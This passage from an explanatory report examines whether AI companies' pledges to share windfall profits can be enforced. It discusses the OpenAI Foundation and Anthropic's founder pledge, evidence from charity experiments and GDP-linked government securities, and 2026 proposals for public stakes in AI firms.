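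So far, little of this wealth has reached anyone else. The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion of grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The $1 billion is about 0.6% of the foundation's assets at the end of 2025.

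The OpenAI Foundation counts as a public charity, so it is exempt from the rule that American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. Aprill explains the reasons for this status in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*. For the Foundation, 5% would be about $8 billion. Its slow start has a practical excuse, because shares in a private company are difficult to sell, but that excuse will weaken if OpenAI goes public.

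### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's attorney general represents its intended beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that these beneficiaries are all of humanity. California's attorney general also had authority, because the nonprofit operates and holds assets there.

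The attorneys general of California and Delaware clearly influenced OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but changed course in May 2025 after talks with both offices. Delaware hired its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. Its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, then agreed not to object, in return for commitments that the foundation would appoint the company's directors and could remove them. On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model.

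The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to get the foundation's written approval before it sells itself or changes its mission. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to weaken the special shares that let it appoint directors. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but no automatic veto.

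These conditions protect the nonprofit's control much more than its money. They set no minimum for the foundation's percentage of the company or for its annual giving. The company also doesn't need the foundation's approval to issue new shares that carry no vote on directors, even though this would reduce the foundation's percentage. California did require the exchange to be financially fair or reasonable for the nonprofit, but it relied on information from OpenAI when it accepted that the exchange met this requirement.

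Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that even the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The overlap between the two boards supports his concern, since directors who would have to defend the foundation against the company also run the company. When the deal closed, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and a second was supposed to serve only the foundation within a year.

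The nonprofit's board tried to use its power in November 2023, when it removed Altman as chief executive, but it reinstated him after nearly all of OpenAI's employees supported him. Petitioners to the attorney general in 2025 attributed this support to the employees' financial stakes. OpenAI called the claim outrageous and said there was no evidence for it. Whatever the employees' motives, the board had the legal right to remove Altman but couldn't keep him out without their backing.

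### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in 2024, claiming the company had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning into a business. He also asked California's attorney general for permission to sue on the state's behalf, but the office refused.

Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). After a three-week trial in May 2026, the jury took about two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it. She dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Fortune, 2026). Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

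The deadlines for suing depended on when the harm happened. OpenAI argued that any harm to Musk took place before August 2021 for one claim, November 2021 for another and August 2022 for a third, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI removed the cap well after all of these dates, so the verdict leaves largely open whether that step was lawful. But the verdict does make promises like this one harder to enforce. If a company loosens its commitments gradually, a donor may think the early changes are too small to justify a lawsuit, and then find that the deadline has passed by the time the large sums appear.

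### Anthropic's founders

All seven of Anthropic's founders have personally pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), which covers the company's filing to go public. Chief executive Dario Amodei had described the pledge as 80% of the founders' wealth in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

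If the founders together owned 10% of Anthropic, the 80% of their stake they pledged would be 8% of the company, or about $140 billion at its value on the first day of trading. That share is close to the 9.8% of profits that O'Keefe and colleagues' example firm would owe, but the founders would owe theirs even if Anthropic's profits never reached a windfall threshold.

As Amodei worded it, however, the pledge names no recipient and sets no deadline, so it is unlikely to be enforceable. A charity could sue only if a founder had promised shares to that charity, and in California, where Anthropic is based, someone would usually also need to have acted on the promise. Anthropic's investors might complain if the filing had misled them about the pledge, but they would struggle to show that they lost money because a founder kept his own shares.

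Each founder can therefore decide when to give and to whom, unless he has signed a separate agreement with a charity. The founders would keep the kind of influence over charitable money that worries Larks, though only over their own fortunes. A founder could also give his shares to a fund that he advises. He could then no longer use them for himself, but he might still have a large say in how the fund spends the money.

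Anthropic's founders don't need to delay their donations to keep voting control. Through a jointly owned company, they hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of most directors. In many companies, founders lose votes when they give away shares, but Anthropic's founders can donate the full 80% they pledged and keep their majority. They lose it only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The charities that receive the shares will therefore have little say in how Anthropic is run.

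Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board. Its trustees can't hold Anthropic stock directly, so they have less to gain from putting profit ahead of the mission. The trust can replace directors it elected if they neglect the company's public purpose. It can't make the founders donate, because they own their shares personally and their pledge doesn't bind the company.

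The trust also has no claim on Anthropic's profits, whereas the OpenAI Foundation has a claim on OpenAI's through its shares. If Anthropic earned $5 trillion in a year, the public would have a right to part of it only through taxes or through shares that charities already owned. The directors the trust elects could adopt a windfall clause, and would have some legal room to do so because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but they don't have to.

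The trust's powers have no end date, but Anthropic said when it first described the trust in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust is therefore a stronger check on ordinary board decisions than on shareholders who are nearly united.

### Other companies

Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which has an AI division, have made no comparable public promise to share extreme profits from AI, though some of these companies or their founders have made broader charitable commitments. Before Google went public in 2004, its founders told prospective shareholders they intended to give about 1% of its equity and profits to philanthropy. In 2015, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged to give 99% of their shares in the company over their lifetimes, through an organisation they control. Musk, who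 runs SpaceX, signed the Giving Pledge, in which very rich people promise to give away most of their wealth.

None of these commitments becomes more demanding as profits approach a windfall. Zuckerberg's and Musk's are personal, like those of Anthropic's founders. OpenAI could reportedly give the US government a 5% stake, which would give the public a different kind of claim (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*).

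### Timing, enforcers and investors

OpenAI was still losing money and short of capital when it removed its cap, which it did by negotiating with the nonprofit entitled to any profits above the cap. This supports the worry that owners will start trying to escape a pledge years before any payment is due. Leike and others had instead imagined a rich company fighting its pledge in court after the windfall arrived.

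OpenAI's investors had leverage because they could withhold money the company needed. Anthropic's founders face less such pressure, because their gifts cost other shareholders nothing. But if the founders own 10% of Anthropic, their pledge can cover at most 10% of any windfall.

The warrant may be the next test of OpenAI's arrangements. It is a contractual right, so the company can't cancel it alone, but the foundation could agree to change it, and most of the foundation's directors also run the company. Changing the warrant doesn't require the 21 days' notice to California that some other decisions do, although an attorney general could still object if the foundation gave up something valuable for too little. The temptation to renegotiate will be greatest if the share price is close to ten times its 2025 level as 2040 approaches, because other shareholders would then have the most to lose.

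Anthropic's founders can show sooner that their promise is real by irrevocably transferring shares to a charity.

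## How people and markets treat promises tied to unlikely events

No AI company has yet owed money under a windfall pledge, so most of the evidence on how people treat promises tied to unlikely events comes from outside AI. It ranges from experiments with £10 prizes to government securities that pay extra when an economy grows quickly. These are analogies, and their differences from a windfall pledge sometimes matter a lot.

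### Promising part of a prize

Kellner, Reinstein and Riener (2018), in *Ex-ante Commitments to "Give if you Win" Exceed Donations After a Win*, tested whether people promise more of a prize before they know if they have won it than they give after winning. Their five experiments had 1,363 usable participants. Before learning whether they had won, one group decided how much they would give to charity if they did. The other group heard about the charity only after winning.

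| Participants | Chance of winning | Average share promised beforehand | Average share given after winning | Could winners back out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British non-students, online | 50% or 10% | 19% | 10% | Yes, but they didn't know this when they promised |
| Essex students and staff, general survey | 50% | 27% | 25% | No |
| Essex students, careers survey | 25% | 9% | 7% | No |
| German students, laboratory | 50% | 20% | 16% | No |
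| Students and staff, Valentine's card website | Not stated | 5% | 1% | Yes, they had to make the payment themselves |

Across the five experiments, people promised about 25% more when asked beforehand. The difference was large and clear in the first and last experiments, but could be due to chance in the other three.

A simple calculation of costs and benefits predicts no difference, because in both groups the donor pays only after winning. Kellner and colleagues suggest loss aversion as one explanation. Someone with an even chance of £10 may think of themselves as having about £5, so a promised £2 comes out of money that doesn't yet feel like theirs. Once they have won, the same £2 feels like a loss. If managers and shareholders feel the same way about a windfall, there is good reason to ask a company early, because it will agree to share more in advance than it would volunteer later.

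The first experiment also tested whether people promise more when they are less likely to win. They promised about £1.61 on average at a 10% chance of winning and £1.97 at 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same promise has only a fifth of the expected cost at 10%, so people should have promised more at those odds if the low expected cost was what made them generous. However, each group had only 80 people, and 10% is still ten times the 1% chance that O'Keefe and colleagues assumed for a windfall.

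Most winners kept their promises. In the online experiment, 30 winners who had promised a gift got a surprise chance to change their minds. None reduced the gift and four increased it. But in the Valentine's experiment, only 12 of the 20 winners who had promised a donation made it.

Kellner and colleagues infer from the online result that this kind of pledge may not need to be legally binding. That seems reasonable when the pledge involves a few pounds and a delay of a few minutes, but the result is much weaker evidence about a company that signs in 2026 and owes $488 billion in 2046, when other people are running it.

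### Promising to give later

Donors also agree to give more if the increase starts later. In a field experiment described in *Give More Tomorrow* (Breman, 2006), a telemarketing company phoned 1,134 people who already gave monthly to the Swedish charity Diakonia. It asked about half of them to increase their donations from the next payment, and the others to do so two months later. The average increase was 32% larger in the second group. A year later, 96.6% of all the donors were still giving, with almost no difference between the groups. *Give more tomorrow* (Breman, 2011) reports this experiment and a second one with consistent results.

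These donors could cancel at any time, but they had to call the charity or their bank to do so, whereas keeping the promise took no effort.

Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021), in *The Pledging Puzzle*, found that donors kept their promises much less often when they had to confirm their gifts. Participants in their laboratory experiment could give immediately, refuse, or promise to give a week later. Of those who promised, 70% backed out. Allowing promises raised the share of participants who gave from 31% to only 35%. A thank-you email sent within an hour of the promise reduced the share of promisers who backed out to below 50%.

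Their explanation is that keen donors simply give, while a promise attracts people who are undecided or find it awkward to refuse. In a related article, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021) point out that Breman studied existing donors, unlike their own participants. This may be another reason her donors were more reliable.

A founder who could hand over shares today but promises to do so later is a little like the people in the experiments who chose to promise. The comparison is unfair to some founders, who may be waiting until they can sell shares in a private company or until they have found a good use for the money. Still, the experiments suggest that pledges should make payment automatic, as O'Keefe's plan would by putting shares in a trust at signing.

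A later high-stakes experiment by the economist Armin Falk and his co-authors helps explain why promises weaken. They found that people get some of the satisfaction of giving from choosing to give, and some from the consequences. Someone who promises to give has already had the satisfaction of choosing before they have to pay. Similarly, a company gains goodwill when it signs a pledge, though it may lose goodwill if it later refuses to pay.

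### Judging small probabilities

Bostrom thought a pledge would be almost free partly because managers and investors ignore remote possibilities. Psychologists have found that people sometimes ignore such possibilities and sometimes give them too much weight.

In experiments that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, most people preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds to a certain 5. Most also preferred a certain loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. In both cases they gave the small probability too much weight. A formula that Kahneman and Tversky later fitted to such choices gives a 1% chance of a loss about the weight of a 4% chance. A founder who thought this way would feel that the earlier $149 million pledge cost about $600 million.

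People tend to underestimate how likely rare events are when they learn about them from experience. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has an 82% chance of not happening in any twenty-year period, and someone who has never seen it may act as if it can't happen. This is one reason many people in flood-prone areas don't buy flood insurance.

Managers at an ordinary company have never seen a windfall and may well ignore the possibility of one. AI founders and investors spend much more time on vivid descriptions of a windfall, so they may give that possibility too much weight. We therefore can't assume that an AI company will underestimate the cost of a pledge.

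People also exaggerate or play down risks when this gives them an excuse not to donate, as Christine Exley found in experiments. Kellner and colleagues, who describe her work, argue that a promise to give after winning offers less of an excuse, because the odds don't affect how a given prize is divided. But a company still has to decide whether a pledge is worth negotiating, and its board could refuse at first because a windfall seems too unlikely, and a few years later because it seems so likely that a pledge would be too expensive.

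### The Giving Pledge and the Founders Pledge

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in 2010. Its signatories promise to give at least half their wealth to charity, while they are alive or in their wills. The promise isn't legally binding, and the organisers don't track who has given what.

Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, estimated the share of wealth each signatory had given away. They divided the signatory's known gifts by the total of those gifts and the signatory's remaining wealth. Their report was for the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that favours higher taxes on billionaires. Of the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in 2010, 32 were still billionaires. The only living signatories from that year who had given at least half were Laura and John Arnold, who had given away about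 $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left. Of the 22 American signatories who had died, eight had given at least half, though some estates were still unsettled.

Much of the shortfall arose because the signatories' fortunes grew so quickly. The combined wealth of the 32 rose by 283%, or 166% after inflation. The closest the Giving Pledge comes to a windfall is the fortune of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, which grew by more than 4,000%, so half of it is now worth over 40 times what half was worth when they signed.

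The method understates the share of wealth that early donors gave, because it counts their old gifts at the original value. Suppose someone with $1 billion gave away half in 2010, and the other half then grew by 283%. They would now have about $1.9 billion, and the method would count them as having given away only 21% of their wealth, although they gave half of what they had at the time.

The Giving Pledge's organisers told Fortune (2025) that the report by Collins and colleagues was misleading and left out gifts to foundations. The second complaint seems to be wrong. Collins and colleagues estimate that the original signatories have given $206 billion, including $164 billion to private foundations. They object that foundations can hold the money for years before it reaches a working charity. A better defence is that the living signatories haven't broken their promise, since they can still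 keep it in their wills.

Signing also isn't a very good guide to who gives. George Soros never signed, but he has given away 76% of his wealth, while Buffett has given away 30%, according to Forbes figures in Fortune (2026). Buffett has given more in dollars.

Signatories can also leave, and the investor Peter Thiel said he had "gently encouraged" some to do so (Fortune, 2026). He had warned Elon Musk that his money would go to left-wing nonprofits chosen by Gates. Signatories can choose their own causes, but the warning shows how worries about who will control the money can weaken a promise long after someone makes it. The organisers replied that in its early years the pledge had helped build norms where few existed.

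The 80% promise by Anthropic's founders has the same legal weakness as the Giving Pledge. Neither depends on a windfall, so we can learn from their records whether people keep such promises, but very little about how people treat unlikely events.

The Founders Pledge is closer in form to a windfall clause. It asks technology entrepreneurs to sign a legally binding commitment, before they sell their companies, to donate at least 2% of their personal proceeds. A founder who never sells owes nothing. According to Kellner and colleagues, the Founders Pledge had recorded 1,200 pledges worth $419 million by March 2018, and 31 donations worth $13 million from founders who had sold.

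Most of the pledges hadn't yet fallen due, so they hadn't been tested, and the difference between those sums doesn't measure broken promises. The founders' pledges were also easier to keep than a pledge to share a windfall would be. Someone who sells a stake for $100 million has the cash in hand and owes as little as $2 million, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues' example firm owes nearly a tenth of its profits every year.

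### Argentina's growth-linked securities

Governments have made contingent promises that involve far more money. Argentina defaulted on its debt in 2001, and in the later restructuring its creditors received only 25–35% of what it had owed them. In 2005 and 2010, it also gave them securities that would pay extra in years when the economy did well. Payments were due only if both the size of the economy and its growth beat a "base case" set out in the contract.

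Investors valued the 2005 securities at about 2 cents per dollar of face value when Argentina issued them. The economy then grew by 8–9% a year until 2007, and the price rose to about 15 cents. By the end of 2012, Argentina had paid out roughly $10 billion. Like the Tesla award, the promise cost far more than most people had expected.

Investors were buying an unfamiliar security from a government that had just defaulted, so the starting price was probably low partly because the government might not pay. The low price therefore doesn't prove that investors had misjudged the odds of growth.

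The bargain was awkward for Argentina either way, because creditors who think a security is worth 2 cents will give up very little to get it, but the government still owes the full amount if the economy booms. A company could face the same problem with a windfall pledge. If employees and the public don't expect the windfall or don't trust the company to share it, the company gets little goodwill for a promise that may later cost it a great deal of money.

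The dispute began in 2014, when Argentina switched from 1993 prices to 2004 prices in measuring its economy. Earlier official estimates had put growth in 2013 well above the roughly 3.2% in the original base case, but the new measure put it at about 3%. Argentina then paid nothing for 2013 or any later year, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. Investors sued in London over the 2013 payment, and the case depended on how the contract required the base case to change when the measure did.

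In April 2023 the High Court ordered Argentina to pay €1.33 billion plus interest on the securities issued in euros. The Court of Appeal dismissed Argentina's appeal in June 2024 (39 Essex Chambers, *Court of Appeal rules on construction of securities*, 2024). Two years later Argentina was still dealing with that judgment and faced large new claims, Maza reported in La Nación (*Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente*, 2026).

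The Argentine case is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to enforce a windfall clause in England. Greenman had worried that a court might value a pledge at the tiny sum it was worth on the day of signing. The English courts instead held Argentina to its payment formula, although investors had once thought the securities nearly worthless. However, the courts were interpreting a debt contract with an explicit formula, and Argentina couldn't avoid the trigger by moving its economic activity to a sister company, as an AI company might. The holders have also waited more than a decade for their money.

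The case is also a warning about measurement. A windfall clause compares a firm's profits with gross world product, and both figures depend on methods that can change. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries makes world output well over 50% larger, which would raise the 1% threshold by the same proportion. The contract therefore needs to name one published measure and specify what happens if its publisher revises the method.

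### Ukraine's warrants

Ukraine issued similar securities, called GDP warrants, when it restructured its debt in 2015. Each year, holders would receive 15% of the value of any economic growth between 3% and 4%, and 40% of the value of any growth above 4%. These rising rates work rather like the brackets in O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule. A cap limited payments only in the early years.

Investors took this promise more seriously than Argentina's. In early 2016 the warrants traded at less than half their face value, but far above 2 cents.

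The trigger worked badly after Russia's full-scale invasion. Ukraine's economy shrank by nearly 30% in 2022 and grew by about 5% in 2023, so Ukraine owed its warrant holders more than $600 million for a year in which it was still much poorer than before the invasion. In 2025 it didn't pay. A fast recovery after the war could have cost it far more. Ukraine's Ministry of Finance estimates in *Ukraine Completes the Restructuring of GDP-Linked Warrants* that payments between 2025 and 2041 could have reached $6–20 billion, depending on growth.

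Ukraine reached a deal on about $20 billion of its other bonds in 2024 but left out the warrants, which were complex and could have required very large payments after the war, according to the news agency UNN. Hedge funds including Aurelius Capital Management and VR Capital then held out for better terms. In December 2025, holders of 99% of the warrants agreed to exchange them. They gave up $2.6 billion of warrants for about $3.5 billion of new bonds, or roughly 134% of face value, and some cash.

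The Financial Express reported that if 75% of the holders agreed, all of them were bound. A windfall pledge with one counterparty would be even easier to renegotiate, because the company would have to persuade only one board.

Ukraine also cancelled $604 million of warrants that it already held, according to InVenture. That was almost a fifth of all the warrants by face value. A company could shrink a windfall pledge in the same way if the public's claim were a tradable security, which O'Keefe called the gold standard for enforcement. The company could quietly buy back the claims while the market still thought a windfall unlikely. The contract could prevent this by barring the company and its affiliates from buying them.

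### Companies compared with people

Donors in the experiments were spending their own money, and a friendly email led some of them to keep their pledges. A board spends shareholders' money and acts on legal advice, so guilt and gratitude probably influence it less. A founder's personal pledge is more like the pledges in the experiments, although the sums are vastly larger.

Governments are a better comparison for a company's pledge because the people in charge change in both. Argentine governments of different parties have resisted the London claim, and they could see the advantage of not paying even if they didn't dislike the original promise. A solvent company is easier to pursue than a state, since courts can seize most of its assets. But a company can disappear or merge with another, which a state can rarely do.

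The investors who fought over these securities had a lot of money at stake. Their persistence supports O'Keefe's idea of selling part of the public's claim to banks and funds that will defend it. But a public trust that sold its claim on an AI windfall while everyone thought the windfall was unlikely would miss out on any later payments, as did creditors who sold Argentina's securities for 2 cents in 2005.

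## Whether voluntary pledges hold off public claims on AI profits

O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that a firm without a pledge would keep its whole windfall, as most estimates of a pledge's cost assume. If one company earned more than 1% of world output while many people lost their jobs to AI, voters would press their government to tax the company heavily or seize it, which could cost the company more than the pledge would. A firm that promises part of its windfall early may therefore be giving up money it would have lost anyway. It also gets credit for generosity, which companies rarely get for paying taxes.

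They also think a pledge could make heavy taxes or seizure less likely, because people who expect a share of the profits have a reason to leave the firm alone. This protection might be strongest abroad. If a firm had promised to share its profits with the whole world, a country that seized its local business would anger other countries that were expecting money.

### What the insurance would have to achieve

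Suppose a firm earns $5 trillion in a year and owes $488 billion under its pledge. Suppose also that, without the pledge, its government would have a 60% chance of imposing a special tax on half the profits, or $2.5 trillion. If the pledge lowers that chance to 50%, it saves the firm $250 billion in expected tax, about half of what the pledge costs. Leaving goodwill aside, the chance would have to fall by about 20 percentage points for the tax savings to cover that cost. The odds of a windfall don't affect this comparison, because the firm would owe the tax and the donation only if the windfall came.

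The calculation assumes that a firm could owe both the pledge and the tax. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively recommend that a suitable tax should replace the pledge. The firm would then owe the $488 billion only if the tax never came, so the pledge's expected cost would fall as the tax became more likely. At a 50% chance of the tax, the expected cost would be $244 billion, slightly less than the $250 billion the pledge saves.

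However, the government loses whatever the firm saves in tax. In this example, it can expect $250 billion less in tax, while the recipients of the pledge can expect $244 billion. If the pledge insured the firm better, the public would lose more. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a fight over the windfall would waste resources on both sides, so avoiding one could leave everyone better off.

### A government that hasn't signed

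The biggest weakness of a pledge as insurance against public claims is that the government hasn't agreed to anything. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a private contract can't stop a state from taxing the windfall, and they don't want it to. Today's government might praise a pledge, and a later one might still tax whatever the firm has left. Like firms, governments have a time-inconsistency problem, because they have good reason to encourage pledges now and ignore them once the money arrives.

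A pledge might also invite larger demands. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that signing could make a firm a target for nationalisation. A firm that offers a tenth of its windfall has partly conceded that the public deserves a share, which makes it harder for the firm to object on principle to a larger one.

For the public, the most important objection is that a pledge could delay a better tax. O'Keefe and colleagues say that elected governments often have more legitimacy than private donors and may be better at making firms pay. They prefer a pledge to a tax in some circumstances, partly because they don't think a global tax on AI profits is politically feasible. They also expect that a company that already has a windfall could spend enormous sums lobbying against a new tax.

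But Congress could also act before the windfall by passing a tax that applies only to profits above 1% of world output, while few companies expect to owe it. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* suggests something similar, with tax rates that could respond to signs such as concentrated gains or extraordinary returns. A later Congress could repeal the tax, but a company would have to win that vote in public, whereas it could settle a pledge privately with one charity. If early pledges persuade politicians that such a tax is unnecessary, Congress may miss the period when it would be easiest to pass.

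A national tax would mostly help the country that collects it, whereas the clause could help everyone. Divided equally, the $488 billion would come to $61 for each person in the world, or about $1,400 for each American. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore don't want a poorly designed national tax to replace a good global pledge, though they would accept a well-designed global tax with broad legitimacy. They think this distinction would be very hard to write into the contract, so they suggest that a firm could petition an independent global body, which would decide whether a tax should replace all or part of the pledge. Without such a check, a firm might lobby for a 2% tax to cancel a 10% pledge.

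### Four proposals in 2026

In 2026, American politicians and AI companies began to seriously discuss public claims on AI profits. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI published policy proposals on 6 April, including a public wealth fund. The fund would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI and could pay its returns directly to them. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

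OpenAI did not specify where the fund's money would come from. But Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, points out that Sam Altman has elsewhere suggested taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the fund kept all its shares, it would own almost 5% of each company after two years and about 22% after ten.

On 5 June, President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). An essay in the magazine Prospect quotes him as speaking of "giving back something to the public". Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that the legal mechanism was unclear.

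Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, proposed a much larger claim the same month. A summary of his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a one-time tax of 50% of the shares of every company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales. The tax would apply to data centres and computing infrastructure as well as AI services, so it would probably include Nvidia, which a pledge by AI developers would not cover. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business. A seven-person commission would manage the fund and vote its shares.

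The $200 million threshold creates a sudden jump in what a company owes, which O'Keefe and colleagues designed their schedule to avoid. A start-up worth $4 billion would lose $2 billion of its value to the tax when its sales passed the threshold, so it would have a strong reason to keep sales just below that level. Investors would also have to believe that the tax would happen only once, and no Congress can guarantee what the next one will do.

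Then, on 2 July, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reportedly proposes handing US government 5 percent stake* (2026). The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the possible gift at 1–5% and reported that the discussions had gone on for more than a year. If so, OpenAI had raised the idea well before Sanders proposed his tax.

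| Proposal | Would it need Congress? | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Yes, if taxes pay for it or the Treasury runs it | OpenAI was reviewing candidates for research grants in June |
| Trump's public stake | Depends on the method | No public details as of July |
| Sanders's 50% tax | Yes | Still a bill in late August |
| OpenAI's 5% gift | Perhaps not to receive the shares, but probably to pay citizens from a government fund | Early talks in July |

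The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (28 August 2026) still treated government stakes in AI companies as a possibility. Federal agencies already hold shares in companies in other industries, such as semiconductors and critical minerals, often through deals to support those industries. An agency might therefore be able to accept OpenAI's shares without a new law. Paying citizens from the fund is harder, because the Constitution requires Congress to authorise spending from the Treasury.

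Sanders's bill could also face a legal challenge. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies might challenge a government acquisition of their shares as a taking of private property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. Sanders's bill calls the transfer a tax, which might help defend it, but the Congressional Research Service expects companies or their shareholders may challenge it anyway. A voluntary gift to the government avoids this problem.

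These events give the insurance argument little support so far. Sanders's summary cites OpenAI's proposed fund, and a similar suggestion from Anthropic, to justify a tax that would take half of each company. He would probably have wanted the tax anyway, but the companies' own proposals made it easier to defend. Their earlier promises earned them no visible credit either. The tax would fall on all owners in proportion to their shares, and the summary mentions no exemption for charities. The OpenAI Foundation would apparently lose half its shares, and so would Anthropic's founders, who have promised to give most of theirs away.

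This is a weak test, though, because none of these companies had signed a windfall clause or earned a windfall. If Sanders's bill fails, that won't show OpenAI's offer stopped it, because a 50% tax would have struggled in Congress anyway.

### Shares now compared with profits later

By November, investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), up from the valuation of about $850 billion that Stan reported in June. A 5% stake would have risen from about $42.5 billion to $62.5 billion, so a fund that received the shares in June would have gained about $20 billion in five months.

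The company could issue new shares instead of spending cash, but this would reduce every existing owner's stake. If the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the company, it would bear roughly $16 billion of the cost. That part of the gift would move wealth from a charity meant to benefit all of humanity to a fund for Americans.

The earlier estimates of a windfall pledge's cost ranged from about $5.5 billion to $104 billion, depending on how likely the windfall is and when it comes. A 9.8% pledge costs more than a 5% stake only if a possible windfall makes up more than about half of the company's value.

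The public's income would also depend on how well the company did. The table uses the 2020 schedule and O'Keefe and colleagues' 2060 economy, and assumes that later share sales don't shrink the 5% stake.

| Company's annual profit | The fund's 5% share | Owed under a windfall clause |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $5 billion | $0 |
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | $7 billion |
| $5 trillion | $250 billion | $488 billion |

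The clause brings in more than a stake only when annual profits exceed about $3.4 trillion. A stake is therefore better for a public that doubts a windfall will come but wants a share of ordinary profits. The clause offers more protection against one company becoming extraordinarily rich, if the company pays.

Like the shares that O'Keefe would put in a trust at signing, the stake would depend less on the company's good faith than a promise of later payments would. The fund would still need protection against dilution. It could keep the shares, or sell them once it found a buyer and spend the money on something else.

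OpenAI's owners might see a 5% gift as reasonably priced insurance against a 50% tax. The tax would cost them $625 billion at the November valuation, so the gift would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of the tax by about ten percentage points. But they would have to make the gift immediately, and a later Congress could still pass the tax.

### A government that profits from AI

The essay in Prospect suggests that Altman may be looking for protection against regulation as well as taxes. A government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would want those companies to succeed and might hesitate to restrain them. If a safety rule reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose $6.25 billion. According to Sanders's summary, his fund would be worth $7 trillion, so a rule that reduced the value of all its companies by 10% would cost it $700 billion.

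The government already has some of this interest, because it takes 21% of corporate profits in federal tax. But a company that makes no profit usually owes no such tax, even if its shares are worth a great deal. Corporate tax also applies to all profitable companies, while the fund would own shares in particular ones, and its managers might want the government to protect those companies from new rivals.

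Selling the shares and investing more widely would reduce this conflict, but the public would give up much of its claim on an AI windfall. OpenAI's paper suggests that the fund could hold a broad range of assets. Sanders would keep the shares and require the commission to promote public safety and workers' welfare as well as the fund's financial health. The commission would use its votes to block decisions that harm the public, but its members would know that a costly safety measure could reduce the payments to every American.

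Norway's experience is a mild warning. Its oil fund owns shares in thousands of companies worldwide, but the money comes from the country's own oil industry. According to the Prospect essay, Norway has made progress on environmental policy but still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic.

### What Americans say they want

*65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports a national survey by Just Capital, a nonprofit that rates companies on how they treat workers and the public. In the survey, 65% said that everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate, including 75% of Democrats, 62% of Republicans and 57% of independents. Just Capital published neither the full question nor the sample size with these results, so small differences between groups may mean little. The reported wording also leaves out costs such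 as lower investment, and omitting costs tends to raise support.

In the survey, almost every group's first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. The youngest respondents leaned instead towards public ownership, share transfers, and spending on retraining and AI safety. These results suggest that people support sharing the money, but they give little reason to think a voluntary pledge would satisfy those who want a tax.

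The pledged sums might also be too small to satisfy people who want the public to share in AI profits. A blog post, *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, argues that the 5% is either based on hype or far too little to cover the damage AI will do. If a fund paid out 5% of its value each year, as Sanders proposes, OpenAI's $62.5 billion would provide about $9 per American. If every company covered by his bill gave 5% of its shares, the payment would be about $100, compared with more than $1,000 under the 50% tax. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to the Prospect essay. Replacing 1% of that would take about $120 billion a year, more than three times what the industry-wide 5% fund would pay out.
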